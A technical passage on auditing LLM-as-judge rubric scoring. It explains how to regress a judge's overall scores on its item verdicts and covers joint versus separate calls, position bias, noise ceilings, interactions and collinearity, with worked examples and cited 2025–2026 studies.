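Sensitivity fell in seven of the eight comparisons, even though the joint prompt included an instruction to treat each criterion independently. Joint calls affected accuracy on single criteria less consistently. Accuracy rose by about 2 points for GPT-5 on both kinds of task, while for Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose by 3.4 points on open-ended tasks and fell by 2.1 on reasoning tasks.

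Mikhailov and colleagues found that judging each criterion in a separate call did not improve accuracy. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights the three possible verdicts (first response, second response or tie) equally. Separate calls lowered macro-F1 by only 0.2 points on average when the judges gave bare verdicts. When the judges also had to write a rationale before each verdict, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and all 12 judges did worse. They ran each judge only once per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

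*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a similar comparison for three newer and cheaper judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on about 5,000 verdicts. Giving the judge the whole rubric in one call raised accuracy by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. The gains for Luna and Gemini came entirely from one set of learner essays. Without those essays, both were slightly less accurate when given the whole rubric, though the differences could be due to chance.

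The type of call still changed many individual verdicts. Luna's verdicts differed between joint and separate calls 24.3% of the time, whereas repeating the joint call on a sample of the same responses changed only 13.8% of verdicts. The gap was also clear for DeepSeek (22.6% and 12.1%) and smaller for Gemini (11.6% and 7.4%). The two kinds of run were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain part of the gap.

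These results are compatible because two judges can be equally accurate and differ in halo. Suppose each gets 20% of its verdicts wrong, but one makes errors at random and the other makes them mostly on responses it liked or disliked overall. Only the second shows halo. Someone who just needs correct verdicts therefore has little reason to pay for separate calls, but estimating weights requires verdicts that can vary independently, and the evidence from Sunkavalli and from Xiong and colleagues favors separate calls for that purpose. The PRIMEAPE results are a reason to ask for the verdicts without rationales, or at least to test with and without them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls meant 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

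In joint calls, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that moving a criterion within the list shifted its average score by up to 0.80 on a five-point scale. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), where models scored summaries of business ventures on eight criteria, reordering the list significantly changed five of GPT-5's scores and all eight of GPT-4o's. The paper advises randomizing the order across runs. A researcher describing a holistic judge already in use should instead keep the order in that judge's prompt, because rotating the criteria gives weights that depend less on position but belong to a slightly different judge.

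### Scores or comparisons

Under absolute scoring, the judge rates one response at a time. A uniformly strict judge does no harm, because the constant term in the regression absorbs the strictness. This is useful because the average severity of Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. A judge that gives almost every response a 7 or an 8 is a more serious problem, because rounding then hides small differences in quality and makes small weights hard to detect.

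In pairwise scoring, the judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the regression predicts the choice from the differences between the responses' item verdicts. Anything the responses share, including the prompt's difficulty, cancels out. If one response is better on every criterion, the choice reveals little about relative weights, so the informative pairs are those in which each response is better on some criterion. The judge in the eight-score example would choose a correct, complete but unclear answer over one that is correct, clear but incomplete, which shows that completeness outweighs clarity when the answer is correct. The absolute scores, 8 and 6, would also show by how much. The two formats may produce different weights, so the researcher should use the format that the judge will use in practice.

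Pairwise judges often favor the response in one position. Across the 12 judges in PRIMEAPE, only 64.8% of verdicts on average stayed the same when the researchers swapped the two responses, with a range from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. This bias can create false weights, because a judge that leans toward the first response will tend to prefer it both on relevance and overall, so relevance will appear to drive the overall verdict. The remedy is to collect every comparison in both orders and combine the two results before running the regression.

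If the winner changes when the order is reversed, the researcher can record a tie, as *Not All Criteria Matter* does when a model compares the importance of two criteria. JudgeProfile drops such pairs instead, which leaves the clearer cases and can make the judge look more predictable than it is.

Judges also need the option to call a tie on individual criteria. Human annotators in PRIMEAPE saw no difference in safety in 94.6% of their comparisons and no difference in truthfulness in 72.4%. The LLM judges chose ties much less often. A judge that has to pick the safer of two equally safe responses may show the halo effect by picking the one it prefers overall.

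### Repeated runs and the verdict scale

Random variation in the overall score worsens the fit and makes the weights less precise, but it doesn't bias the raw coefficients. Random variation in a verdict pulls that criterion's coefficient toward zero and can shift its weight to a related criterion. Verdicts therefore need repeated runs at least as much as overall scores do.

The number of runs needed depends on the judge. In Sunkavalli's audit, nine of the 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs. The overall scores should still come from runs at the temperature used in practice. Repeated runs can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

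Yes/no verdicts make each coefficient easy to interpret as the points gained by meeting that criterion. But they discard differences among responses that all pass or all fail, and they carry little information when nearly every response passes. The variance of a yes/no verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that pass, so it falls from 0.25 when half pass to 0.0475 when 95% do.

Graded verdicts keep more detail if the judge uses the whole scale. On the learner essays in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while no LLM judge put more than 4.2% there. An ordinary regression also assumes that all steps on the scale are equal, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 4 to 5. According to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), changing the scale affects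 how reliable the scores are, and more detailed instructions make them more consistent across prompt wordings. It is worth defining each level in writing and trying the scale on a few dozen responses first.

### Which responses, and how many

Trade-offs are rare in natural samples. In PRIMEAPE, human annotators preferred different responses on different criteria in only 10.2% of comparisons. Xiong and colleagues selected their cases for such conflicts, and 315 of the 425 had them. The researcher can also construct responses, for example by editing one criterion at a time. Selecting or constructing cases makes the criteria less correlated and the coefficients more precise, but the fit and the variance shares then describe the artificial set.

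A standard formula helps to decide how many responses to collect. It gives the approximate standard error of a standardised coefficient (the β in Hoffman's formula for relative weights):

standard error = √[(1 − R²) / (n(1 − Rₖ²))]

Here n is the number of responses, and R² again measures the fit of the whole regression. Rₖ² is the share of variation in the verdicts on criterion k that the verdicts on the other criteria explain. If the criteria are uncorrelated, Rₖ² is 0. In that case, with R² = 0.6 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.4/200), or about 0.045. The 95% confidence interval is then the estimate plus or minus about 0.09, and two coefficients have to differ by about 0.12 before the difference is clearly more than noise.

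Correlated criteria need more data. In Sunkavalli's audit, the average correlation between a judge's raw scores on the five competencies was between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge. If every pair of five criteria correlates at 0.6, Rₖ² is 0.51 and the standard error rises to 0.064, so the researcher needs about 410 responses to get back to 0.045. At a correlation of 0.79, the researcher needs about 770 responses. Halo can therefore make a regression look better by raising R², but it also raises Rₖ², which makes the estimates of the individual weights less precise.

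The formula treats each response as independent. If the judge scores 200 responses five times each, n is still 200, not 1,000. Averaging the repeated scores does reduce noise, which should raise R². Ten responses to each of 20 prompts also carry less information than one response to each of 200 prompts. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for LLM-judge scores, recommends error estimates that account for this kind of clustering.

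### What to record

Some of these details are impossible to reconstruct later. All five of the model updates in Sunkavalli's audit changed the judge's severity, in one case by 133 points out of 1,000, so verdicts and overall scores should also come from the same version of the judge, within a few days of each other if possible. A usable record includes:

- the exact model version, the dates, the temperature and the reasoning setting
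- the full text of every prompt, including the order of the criteria and the scale
- the source of each verdict, and whether it shared a call with other verdicts or with the overall score
- whether the judge wrote a rationale, and whether that came before or after the verdict
- for pairwise judgments, the results in both orders and the rule for ties and reversals
- every raw score from every run, including failed calls and refusals to give a verdict
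- the distribution of overall scores, and how many responses met each criterion
- how the researcher chose or constructed the responses, and which ones share a prompt

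## Regressing the overall score on the item verdicts

Regression finds the weights that best reproduce the judge's overall scores from its item verdicts. The appropriate regression model depends on whether the judge returns a fine-grained score, a coarse score or a choice between two responses.

### A model for each kind of output

For a score with many levels, such as 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, linear regression is usually good enough:

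score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ + error

Each c is an item verdict, each w is a weight to estimate, and the intercept b is the predicted score of a response that meets none of the criteria. The regression picks the values of w and b that minimize the sum of squared errors. *Autorubric* regressed students' marks without an intercept, because a student who met no criterion should get a zero. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't give a zero, so its regression needs an intercept.

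Linear regression assumes equal steps in the overall score, as it does in graded verdicts. On a coarse scale this can be badly wrong, for instance if a judge gives a 4 to anything acceptable and a 5 only to exceptional work. Ordinal regression drops the assumption. It places each response on a continuous scale of quality and estimates the thresholds that divide that scale into scores:

probability of a score of m or lower = σ(tₘ − (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ))

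Here tₘ is the threshold between m and the next score up. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a probability. Suppose the threshold between 4 and 5 is 3. A response with a weighted sum of 2 then has a 27% chance of getting a 5, and meeting one more criterion with a weight of 1 raises the chance to 50%. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the ratings of several judges, estimates separate thresholds for each judge, so a 4 from a lenient judge can indicate lower quality than a 4 from a strict one.

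For pairwise choices, logistic regression predicts the winner from the differences between the two responses' verdicts:

probability of choosing the first response = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ)

With yes/no verdicts, each d is 1 if only the first response meets the criterion, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The intercept b now measures a preference for whichever response comes first. Suppose the weights on correctness, completeness and clarity are 2, 1 and 0.5, and b is 0.2. If the first response is correct and the second is better on the other two criteria, the sum is 0.2 + 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the judge chooses the correct response 67% of the time. In the opposite order, this falls to 57%. If the judge can also call a tie, or say that one response is "much better", the ordinal model uses the same differences.

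Logistic weights depend on how consistent the judge is. A noisier judge gets smaller weights on every criterion even if its priorities are the same, so it is safer to compare judges by the ratios of their weights. If a judge is perfectly consistent, the estimates grow without limit. For example, if the judge in the eight-score example always chose the higher-scoring response, a weighted sum could predict every choice, and larger weights would always fit slightly better.

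### Fitting the judge in eight scores

A linear regression on the eight scores from the earlier example gives

score = 1.5 + 4 × correct + 2 × complete + 1 × clear

| Code (correct, complete, clear) | Judge's score | Predicted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 001 | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 010 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 011 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 101 | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
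| 110 | 8 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| 111 | 9 | 8.5 | +0.5 |

The average score is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 44. The squared residuals add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2. The regression therefore explains 42/44 of the variance, an R² of about 0.95.

Every residual is half a point, but the signs have a pattern. The residual is positive when the verdicts on correctness and completeness are the same and negative when they differ. This is the interaction between the two criteria, and adding their product to the regression captures it:

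score = 2 + 3 × correct + 1 × complete + 1 × clear + 2 × (correct × complete)

This reproduces all eight scores exactly. The coefficient on completeness has dropped from 2 to 1 because it is now the effect of completeness on a wrong answer. For a correct answer, the product adds another 2. If the verdicts were coded as −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1, the coefficients would stay at 4, 2 and 1, with an interaction of 2. A paper that reports weights from a model with interactions should therefore state which coding it used.

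The interaction accounts for only 5% of the variance in overall scores, but the additive formula, which omits it, explains just half of the variance among wrong answers. It scores a wrong but complete answer one point higher than a wrong but clear one, although the judge gives both a 3. If a developer used the formula in place of the judge in training, the model would earn 2 points for making a wrong answer complete, twice what the judge would give. These errors barely lower the overall R² because most of the variation in scores comes from correctness.

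Testing every possible interaction is rarely practical. The number of pairs grows from 10 with five criteria to 190 with 20. In a balanced set of yes/no verdicts, an interaction also has twice the standard error of an ordinary weight, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many responses. A reasonable approach is to choose a few plausible interactions in advance, such as correctness with each of the other criteria.

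### Standardising, penalties and held-out cases

Raw coefficients are in points of the overall score, so they are easy to interpret when every verdict is yes/no. If some verdicts are yes/no and others run from 1 to 5, the coefficients aren't comparable, because one unit is the full range of a yes/no verdict but only a quarter of the range from 1 to 5. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation (standardising) solves this. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.5 for each verdict and 2.35 for the overall score, so the standardised coefficient for correctness is 4 × 0.5/2.35, or 0.85. The coefficients for completeness and clarity are 0.43 and 0.21. The squares of these three coefficients are the variance shares given earlier.

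But standardised coefficients, like variance shares, depend on the set of responses. If 90% of the responses were clear instead of half, and the criteria remained uncorrelated, the standardised coefficient for clarity would fall from 0.21 to 0.13, while the raw coefficient would stay at 1. It is best to report both.

With many criteria and few responses, the estimates can swing wildly from one sample to the next. Regularisation steadies them by adding a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression, the most common form, minimises

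(sum of squared errors) + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the eight-score example, λ = 2 would halve the weights to 2, 1 and 0.5. With 100 responses of each kind, the same penalty would shrink them by only 1%. The penalty also keeps logistic weights finite when the judge is perfectly predictable. Since it acts on the size of the weights, the verdicts should be on a common scale first. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written literature surveys, uses a penalty of this kind to learn rubric weights, and its researchers fixed λ at 0.01 before the main evaluation. Fixing λ in advance, or choosing it by prediction error on data set aside for the purpose, prevents a researcher from trying values until the weights look right. Another method, the lasso, sets some weights to exactly zero, which readers can easily mistake for proof that the judge ignores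 those criteria.

R² on the data used for fitting always overstates how well a model predicts, because every added term picks up some chance variation. Terms unrelated to the score explain, on average, a share of the variance equal to their number divided by n − 1, where n is the number of responses. With 200 responses, 5 such terms would appear to explain 2.5% of the variance and 20 would appear to explain 10%. Fitting the weights on, say, 80% of the responses and measuring R² on the rest avoids this bias. All responses to the same prompt should go on the same side of the split, or the measured R² will still be too high.

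### How well verdicts explained four older judges

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of regression to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. On each question, a judge compared a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model, using a rubric with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In a single reply, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion, considered how much each should count for the task, and gave an overall verdict. Each verdict was one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the researchers converted to numbers from 1 to 5.

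They regressed the overall verdict on the five item verdicts, then fitted a second, polynomial model that added the square of each verdict and the product of each pair. They named the higher of the two R² values "schematic adherence". The polynomial model contains the linear one, so its R² on the same data can't be lower.

| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
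| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

The verdicts on different items were also strongly correlated. In one setting, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that criteria with different names behave like a single one. They combined several checks for it into an index of "psychometric validity", which is higher when a benchmark's scores on the same criterion are consistent across questions and its scores on different criteria are distinct.

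The rubric may have caused some of the collapse. Its definitions of correctness and conciseness both included the statement that short answers typically score higher. The judge also gave all its verdicts in one reply, which encourages a halo effect.

Feuer and colleagues tested whether scoring the criteria together caused the problems by having judges score correctness, conciseness and style separately. They found that the models' scores changed dramatically but their ranking stayed largely the same, and concluded that joint scoring was not the cause. The ranking is weak evidence for this because it averages over hundreds of questions. Two sets of verdicts can produce the same ranking and still differ on many individual answers, which would affect a regression on individual verdicts. Separate calls might therefore still have lowered the correlations or changed the R² values.

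The fit became almost perfect when the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which summarise each model's wins and losses in one number. The linear R² rose to 0.998 and the polynomial R² to 1.000. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. Averaging probably explains part of the rise, since each rating combines hundreds of verdicts and random errors mostly cancel out. Each set also had at most 12 models, so if the regression had one row per model, a polynomial with 20 terms would have fitted perfectly whatever the ratings were.

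These 2025 results are for judges that are now badly out of date. The GPT-3.5-Turbo version dates from January 2024 and the GPT-4o-mini version from July 2024. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) studies the same four judges but reuses the earlier paper's adherence figures, so it is not a replication.

Newer evidence is indirect but more favorable. In Sunkavalli's 2026 audit, no judge's average correlation between criteria was above 0.79, even though each judge scored all the criteria in one call. Cao and colleagues predicted about 82% of overall choices with logistic models fitted to 21 judges. Neither figure is directly comparable with schematic adherence, because the tasks and measures differ.

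### Estimating the noise ceiling

Some of the unexplained variance must be random, but Feuer and colleagues read the unexplained variance as a sign that judges depart from their own rubric. The 2026 follow-up makes the stronger claim that the departures "cannot be captured by any weighting of the explicit factors".

The noise ceiling shows how much. To estimate it, the researcher scores each response several times with the same prompt and splits the variance into two parts. N is the noise variance, the average variance among repeated scores of the same response. V is the real variance between responses, which is the variance of their average scores minus N/m, where m is the number of runs. The reliability of a single score is then

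reliability = V / (V + N)

Suppose over five runs N is 0.8 and the average scores have a variance of 2.56. Then V is 2.56 − 0.8/5 = 2.40, and the reliability is 2.40/(2.40 + 0.8) = 0.75. This is the highest R² that any model of single scores could be expected to reach. (Hoffman's ceiling was the square root of reliability because he was working with correlations.) Dividing a model's R² by the reliability gives the share of repeatable variance it explains, so a model with an R² of 0.60 explains 0.60/0.75 = 80% of that variance.

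In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The reliability of a single score was 0.748, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.87. If a regression on those scores had an R² of 0.60, its estimated relative fit would be 80%, with an interval from 69% to just over 100%, so 20 responses are too few to tell a mediocre regression from a perfect one. Averaging the five runs raised the reliability to 0.937, so a regression on the averages should have an R² of about 0.75 with the same weights.

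The ceiling depends on the set of responses as well as on the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that reliability depends on how much the scored samples vary in quality. If N stays at 0.8 but the responses are so alike that V is also 0.8, reliability drops from 0.75 to 0.50.

A researcher has to estimate the ceiling on explained variance from the same responses as the regression, or from a random sample of them, because a judge's reliability depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two judges score pairs of closely matched answers to 29 questions 50 times. Reliability was only 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini, but the answers' scores averaged 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, so there was little real variation to detect. On Arena-Hard-Auto, item verdicts explained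 73.8% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, which would be impossible if 0.575 were its ceiling everywhere.

For pairwise choices, a ceiling on accuracy is easier to interpret. The best possible model predicts the judge's more common verdict on each pair and is wrong whenever the judge departs from it. In Yagubyan's study, 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the most common one, so a model that ignored the order of the responses could predict at most about 86% of them. This check is still needed at temperature zero, where *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a fixed version of a judge varied enough between identical runs to change the winner of close comparisons.

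The calculation assumes that the item verdicts come from separate calls. If the judge gives them in the same reply as the overall verdict, the same random variation may affect both, and the R² can exceed the ceiling. This makes the 2025 figures harder to correct. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give a rough idea of how much noise there might have been. They ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which the judge picks the better model. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A DeepSeek-R1 distilled model scored only 0.507. Qwen3-32B scored 0.563 and gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

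### Other reasons for a poor fit

Coarse scales lower the fit even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a judge computes an exact weighted sum, and the sums follow a bell curve. If it reports only whether each sum is above or below the average, a linear regression can explain at most 64% of the variance in its verdicts. With five equally common labels, the limit is 89%. Judges often worsen the problem by using only part of their scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when judges rated responses one at a time, scores clustered near the top and ties were pervasive.

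The effect of failed parsing on R² depends on whether single verdicts or whole replies fail. When Feuer and colleagues could not extract a verdict from a reply, they recorded "no preference". DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning had a failure rate between 13% and 21%, depending on the set of models being compared. If only the overall verdicts had failed, at random, a 15% failure rate would have cut a perfect R² to about 0.85. But the failure rates were nearly identical for all five criteria, which suggests that whole replies failed. In that case, all six verdicts became ties, which a weighted sum fits very well, so failed parsing is unlikely to be the main reason for DeepSeek's poor fit. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 33% of safety verdicts failed, compared with 0.12% of correctness verdicts, so any weight estimated for safety would be unreliable.

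Dropping failed replies is better than recording them as ties. *VoirDire* (2026), another method for combining judges, discards ratings that are missing, unparsable or out of range. The researcher should still check whether failures are more common for some kinds of response, since dropping those would bias the sample. A simpler output format may prevent these failures. Sunkavalli asked for short structured replies and could parse every one.

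The judge's instruction to decide how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain" is a more serious problem for Feuer and colleagues' reading. A judge that obeyed would change its weights from question to question, but the regression fits one set of weights to all questions and counts the changes as unexplained variance. Suppose a judge gives correctness a weight of 3 and style a weight of 1 on coding questions, and reverses them on creative writing. If the two kinds of question are equally common and the verdicts are uncorrelated, the regression gives weights of 2 and 2 and explains only 80% of the variance, even though the judge is following its instructions. Fitting separate weights to each type of question would fix this, but adding squares and products of the verdicts wouldn't, because the verdicts don't indicate the type of question.

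Combining the criteria non-linearly seems to matter less here. The polynomial model raised R² by only 0.02 to 0.04, so curved effects and interactions between pairs of criteria explain little additional variance. The model could still miss all-or-nothing rules, such as rejecting any response with a serious factual error.

Together, these causes could reduce the R² of a judge that followed the rubric perfectly to about 0.36. This rough estimate multiplies 0.5 for DeepSeek's reliability, 0.89 for a five-label scale and 0.8 for weights that vary by task. DeepSeek's R² was not much lower with reasoning, at 0.29, but without reasoning it was 0.10 to 0.13, which is harder to explain this way. An R² of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that a judge ignores its rubric. The estimate proves nothing about DeepSeek itself, because its inputs come from another benchmark and from invented examples.

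Of the causes listed, only missing criteria would support Feuer and colleagues. They told judges in the prompt not to favor longer responses, so adding length to the regression would test this cause directly. If length improved predictions on held-out cases, the judge would probably be rewarding it despite the instruction, although length might also be making up for errors in the completeness verdicts.

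A researcher can separate some of these causes by grouping responses that have the same verdict on every criterion. Any formula based on the verdicts gives all the responses in a group the same score, so the variance between groups is the most that any such formula could explain. Suppose a weighted sum explains 60% of the variance, the group averages explain 70% and the reliability is 0.80. Then 10% of the variance comes from combining the verdicts non-additively and 20% is noise. The remaining 10% is repeatable but does not depend on the recorded verdicts. Only that last part could come from criteria outside the rubric, but it could also come from task-specific weights or errors in the verdicts.

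This works well for a few yes/no criteria. But five criteria with five labels each have 3,125 possible combinations, so most groups would be empty or contain a single response. The researcher can then use a flexible model such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and compare its held-out R² with that of the weighted sum.

### Why a good fit can have the wrong weights

A high R² shows that a weighted sum predicts the judge's scores, but very different weights may predict them almost as well if the criteria are correlated. For example, a judge's scores might be exactly 4 × correct + 2 × complete + 1 × clear. If the three verdicts are uncorrelated and vary equally, a formula with the reversed weights 1, 2 and 4 explains only 33% of the variance in the scores. If every pair of verdicts has a correlation of 0.93, as most pairs did in Feuer and colleagues' study, the reversed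 formula explains 97%. With a little noise and a modest sample, the regression could easily pick weights close to the reversed ones.

Omitting an influence such as length from the regression can also distort the weights while barely lowering the R². Better prediction doesn't guarantee better weights. When Cao and colleagues gave one small judge a rubric chosen to match a set of reference labels, it predicted the labels more accurately, but its fitted weights moved further from those that best explained the labels.

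Testing on held-out cases doesn't solve this problem, because held-out responses normally come from the same source as the rest. They have the same correlations between criteria, so a formula with the wrong weights predicts them just as well. The errors appear only when the correlations change, for example when a new model writes answers that are complete but wrong.

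## Separating the influence of criteria that rise and fall together

Item verdicts are correlated partly because of halo and overlapping definitions, but much of the correlation comes from the responses themselves, so even a perfect judge would record it. A capable model reasons soundly, which usually leads to a correct answer, and a weak model often fails at both.

Mixing responses from different models is enough to create a correlation between criteria. Suppose a strong model meets each of two criteria 90% of the time, a weak model meets each 10% of the time, and the criteria are unrelated within each model's responses. In a sample drawn equally from both models, the two verdicts have a correlation of 0.64. A simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows the same effect on ten-item checklists. It used KR-20, which measures how consistently the items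 of a checklist rank the responses. When every response had the same chance of meeting an item, KR-20 was 0.007. When that chance varied widely between responses, KR-20 was 0.679, which implies an average correlation of about 0.17 between items. The judge's error rate was 4.72% in both cases.

### Two criteria with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose a judge's score depends on correctness and reasoning, both graded and both standardised to a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, and the overall score also has a variance of 1:

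score = 0.6 × correctness + 0.2 × reasoning + noise

Suppose a judge gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and reasoning a weight of 0.2, and the two criteria have a correlation of 0.9. The score's correlation is then 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.78 with correctness and 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.74 with reasoning. These correlations are nearly equal, even though correctness has three times the weight, because each includes some of the other criterion's influence.

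Simple correlations are a poor guide to weights when criteria rise and fall together. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), a Llama 3 judge ranked summaries of Java code on five criteria. Four had rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92 with the aggregate ranking, and conciseness had 0.40. The paper suggests that all four contribute strongly, but the correlations could look much the same if only one mattered and the other three closely tracked it.

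Regression can separate correctness from reasoning because it compares responses that have the same reasoning score but differ in correctness. At a correlation of 0.9, these differences are small, because only 19% of the variance in correctness remains once reasoning is fixed. With 200 responses, the earlier formula gives a standard error of about 0.10 for each coefficient, so the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.40 to 0.80 for correctness and 0.00 to 0.40 for reasoning. In about half of samples this size, the effect of reasoning would not be statistically significant.

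When the estimated weight on correctness is too high, the estimated weight on reasoning is usually too low. These errors mostly cancel in the sum of the two weights, 0.8, which has a standard error of only 0.045, but they add up in the difference, 0.4, which has a standard error of 0.20.

A common measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor (VIF), the factor by which correlation among the criteria multiplies the variance of a coefficient. It equals 1/(1 − Rₖ²), where Rₖ² is the share of variation in one criterion that the others explain. Here it is 5.3, so the researcher would need about 1,050 responses to get the precision that 200 would give if the criteria were uncorrelated and the noise were the same. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) points out that the VIF separates the effect of correlation from that of a small sample, and cites a rule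 of thumb that a VIF above 10 is severe. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) treats values from 4 to 10 as moderate, and Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, use a threshold of 5. The standard error is more useful than any of these cut-offs because it also reflects the number of responses.

Criterion scores can be much more strongly correlated in real data than in the example. Zhao and colleagues studied three LLM graders that scored 3,041 student answers in computer science. Each grader gave its scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology in one reply. The correlations between these scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, and the VIF reached 44.6 for one of Qwen-flash's scores. With a VIF that high, a coefficient estimated from 3,041 answers is about as precise as one estimated from 68 answers with uncorrelated scores.

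The regressions in that study predicted the human instructors' grades, so the coefficients are not the LLMs' weights. They still show how confusing collinearity can be. DeepSeek's terminology score had a correlation of 0.65 with the instructors' grades but a coefficient of −0.12. The coefficient measures the association among answers with the same coverage and reasoning scores, so its negative sign does not mean that instructors generally penalised good terminology.

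### Why wrong weights predict so well

The true weights in the example explain 61.6% of the variance in the overall score. Other weights do nearly as well:

| Weights on correctness and reasoning | Variance explained, correlation 0.9 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 (true) | 0.616 | 0.400 |
| Equal | 0.608 | 0.320 |
| Correctness only | 0.608 | 0.360 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 (swapped) | 0.584 | 0.144 |

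The swap does far less harm when the criteria are correlated, as with the reversed weights in the earlier three-criterion example. At a correlation of 0.9, the swap loses 3 percentage points, and weighting the criteria equally loses less than one. Psychologists call this a flat maximum, because the fit hardly falls as the weights move away from the best ones.

In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued for using "improper" models, whose weights do not come from fitting the outcome and may, for example, be equal or random. In one data set, psychology students at Illinois predicted other students' grades. Models fitted to these judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the actual grades. Random weights with only their signs fixed correctly averaged 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60. A fitted model can therefore predict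 well even if its weights are not specific to the judge.

Dawes also reported that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before it predicts new cases better than equal weights do. Recovering the weights themselves can take far more cases. In the two-criterion example, the ratio of the weights is still very uncertain with 100 responses per criterion.

Cao and colleagues found a similar flatness in LLM judges. They replaced each judge's fitted weights on 87 attributes with those of Qwen3.5-27B, while keeping the judge's own attribute verdicts. Accuracy in predicting the judge's choices fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%, although the average correlation between different judges' weights was just 0.61. This flatness is acceptable to a developer who wants to imitate a judge inexpensively on similar responses, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the judge rewards.

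### Ridge regression and grouping

Ridge regression is a common remedy for collinearity. With 200 responses and a penalty of λ = 20, the estimates in the example would average about 0.48 for correctness and 0.28 for reasoning, and their standard errors would fall from 0.10 to about 0.05. However, the estimates would be biased, so the smaller standard errors would make them look more accurate than they are. The penalty reduces the sum of the weights only from 0.80 to 0.76, but it halves the difference between them, from 0.40 to 0.20. The new weights still explain 61.4% of the variance, so the change hardly affects prediction. Ridge regression is designed to predict well on new data, so a researcher who uses it to compare weights should show how the comparison changes with λ.

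Grouping the two criteria means estimating one weight for both instead of a separate weight for each. If the researcher replaces correctness and reasoning with their average, the coefficient is 0.8, with a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 0.89. This is the estimated increase in the overall score when both criteria rise by one standard deviation.

The groups should make sense to a reader of the rubric, and the researcher should choose them before looking at the coefficients. Long lists of criteria usually need grouping. On average across Cao and colleagues' 21 judges, "depth" had the smallest weight of all 87 attributes, about a quarter of the average size. Depth may still matter to LLM judges, because the list also included explanatory depth, detail level, breadth, completeness and informativeness, which may have absorbed its influence.

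Someone writing the criteria from scratch can avoid some of this by keeping them distinct. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of answers in qualitative interviews, used characteristics chosen to be distinct and obtained low VIFs. Relevance to the research question was by far the strongest predictor of quality, and it remained so when the researchers relabelled all the data with a different judge model and with two new sets of prompts.

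### Sharing out the explained variance

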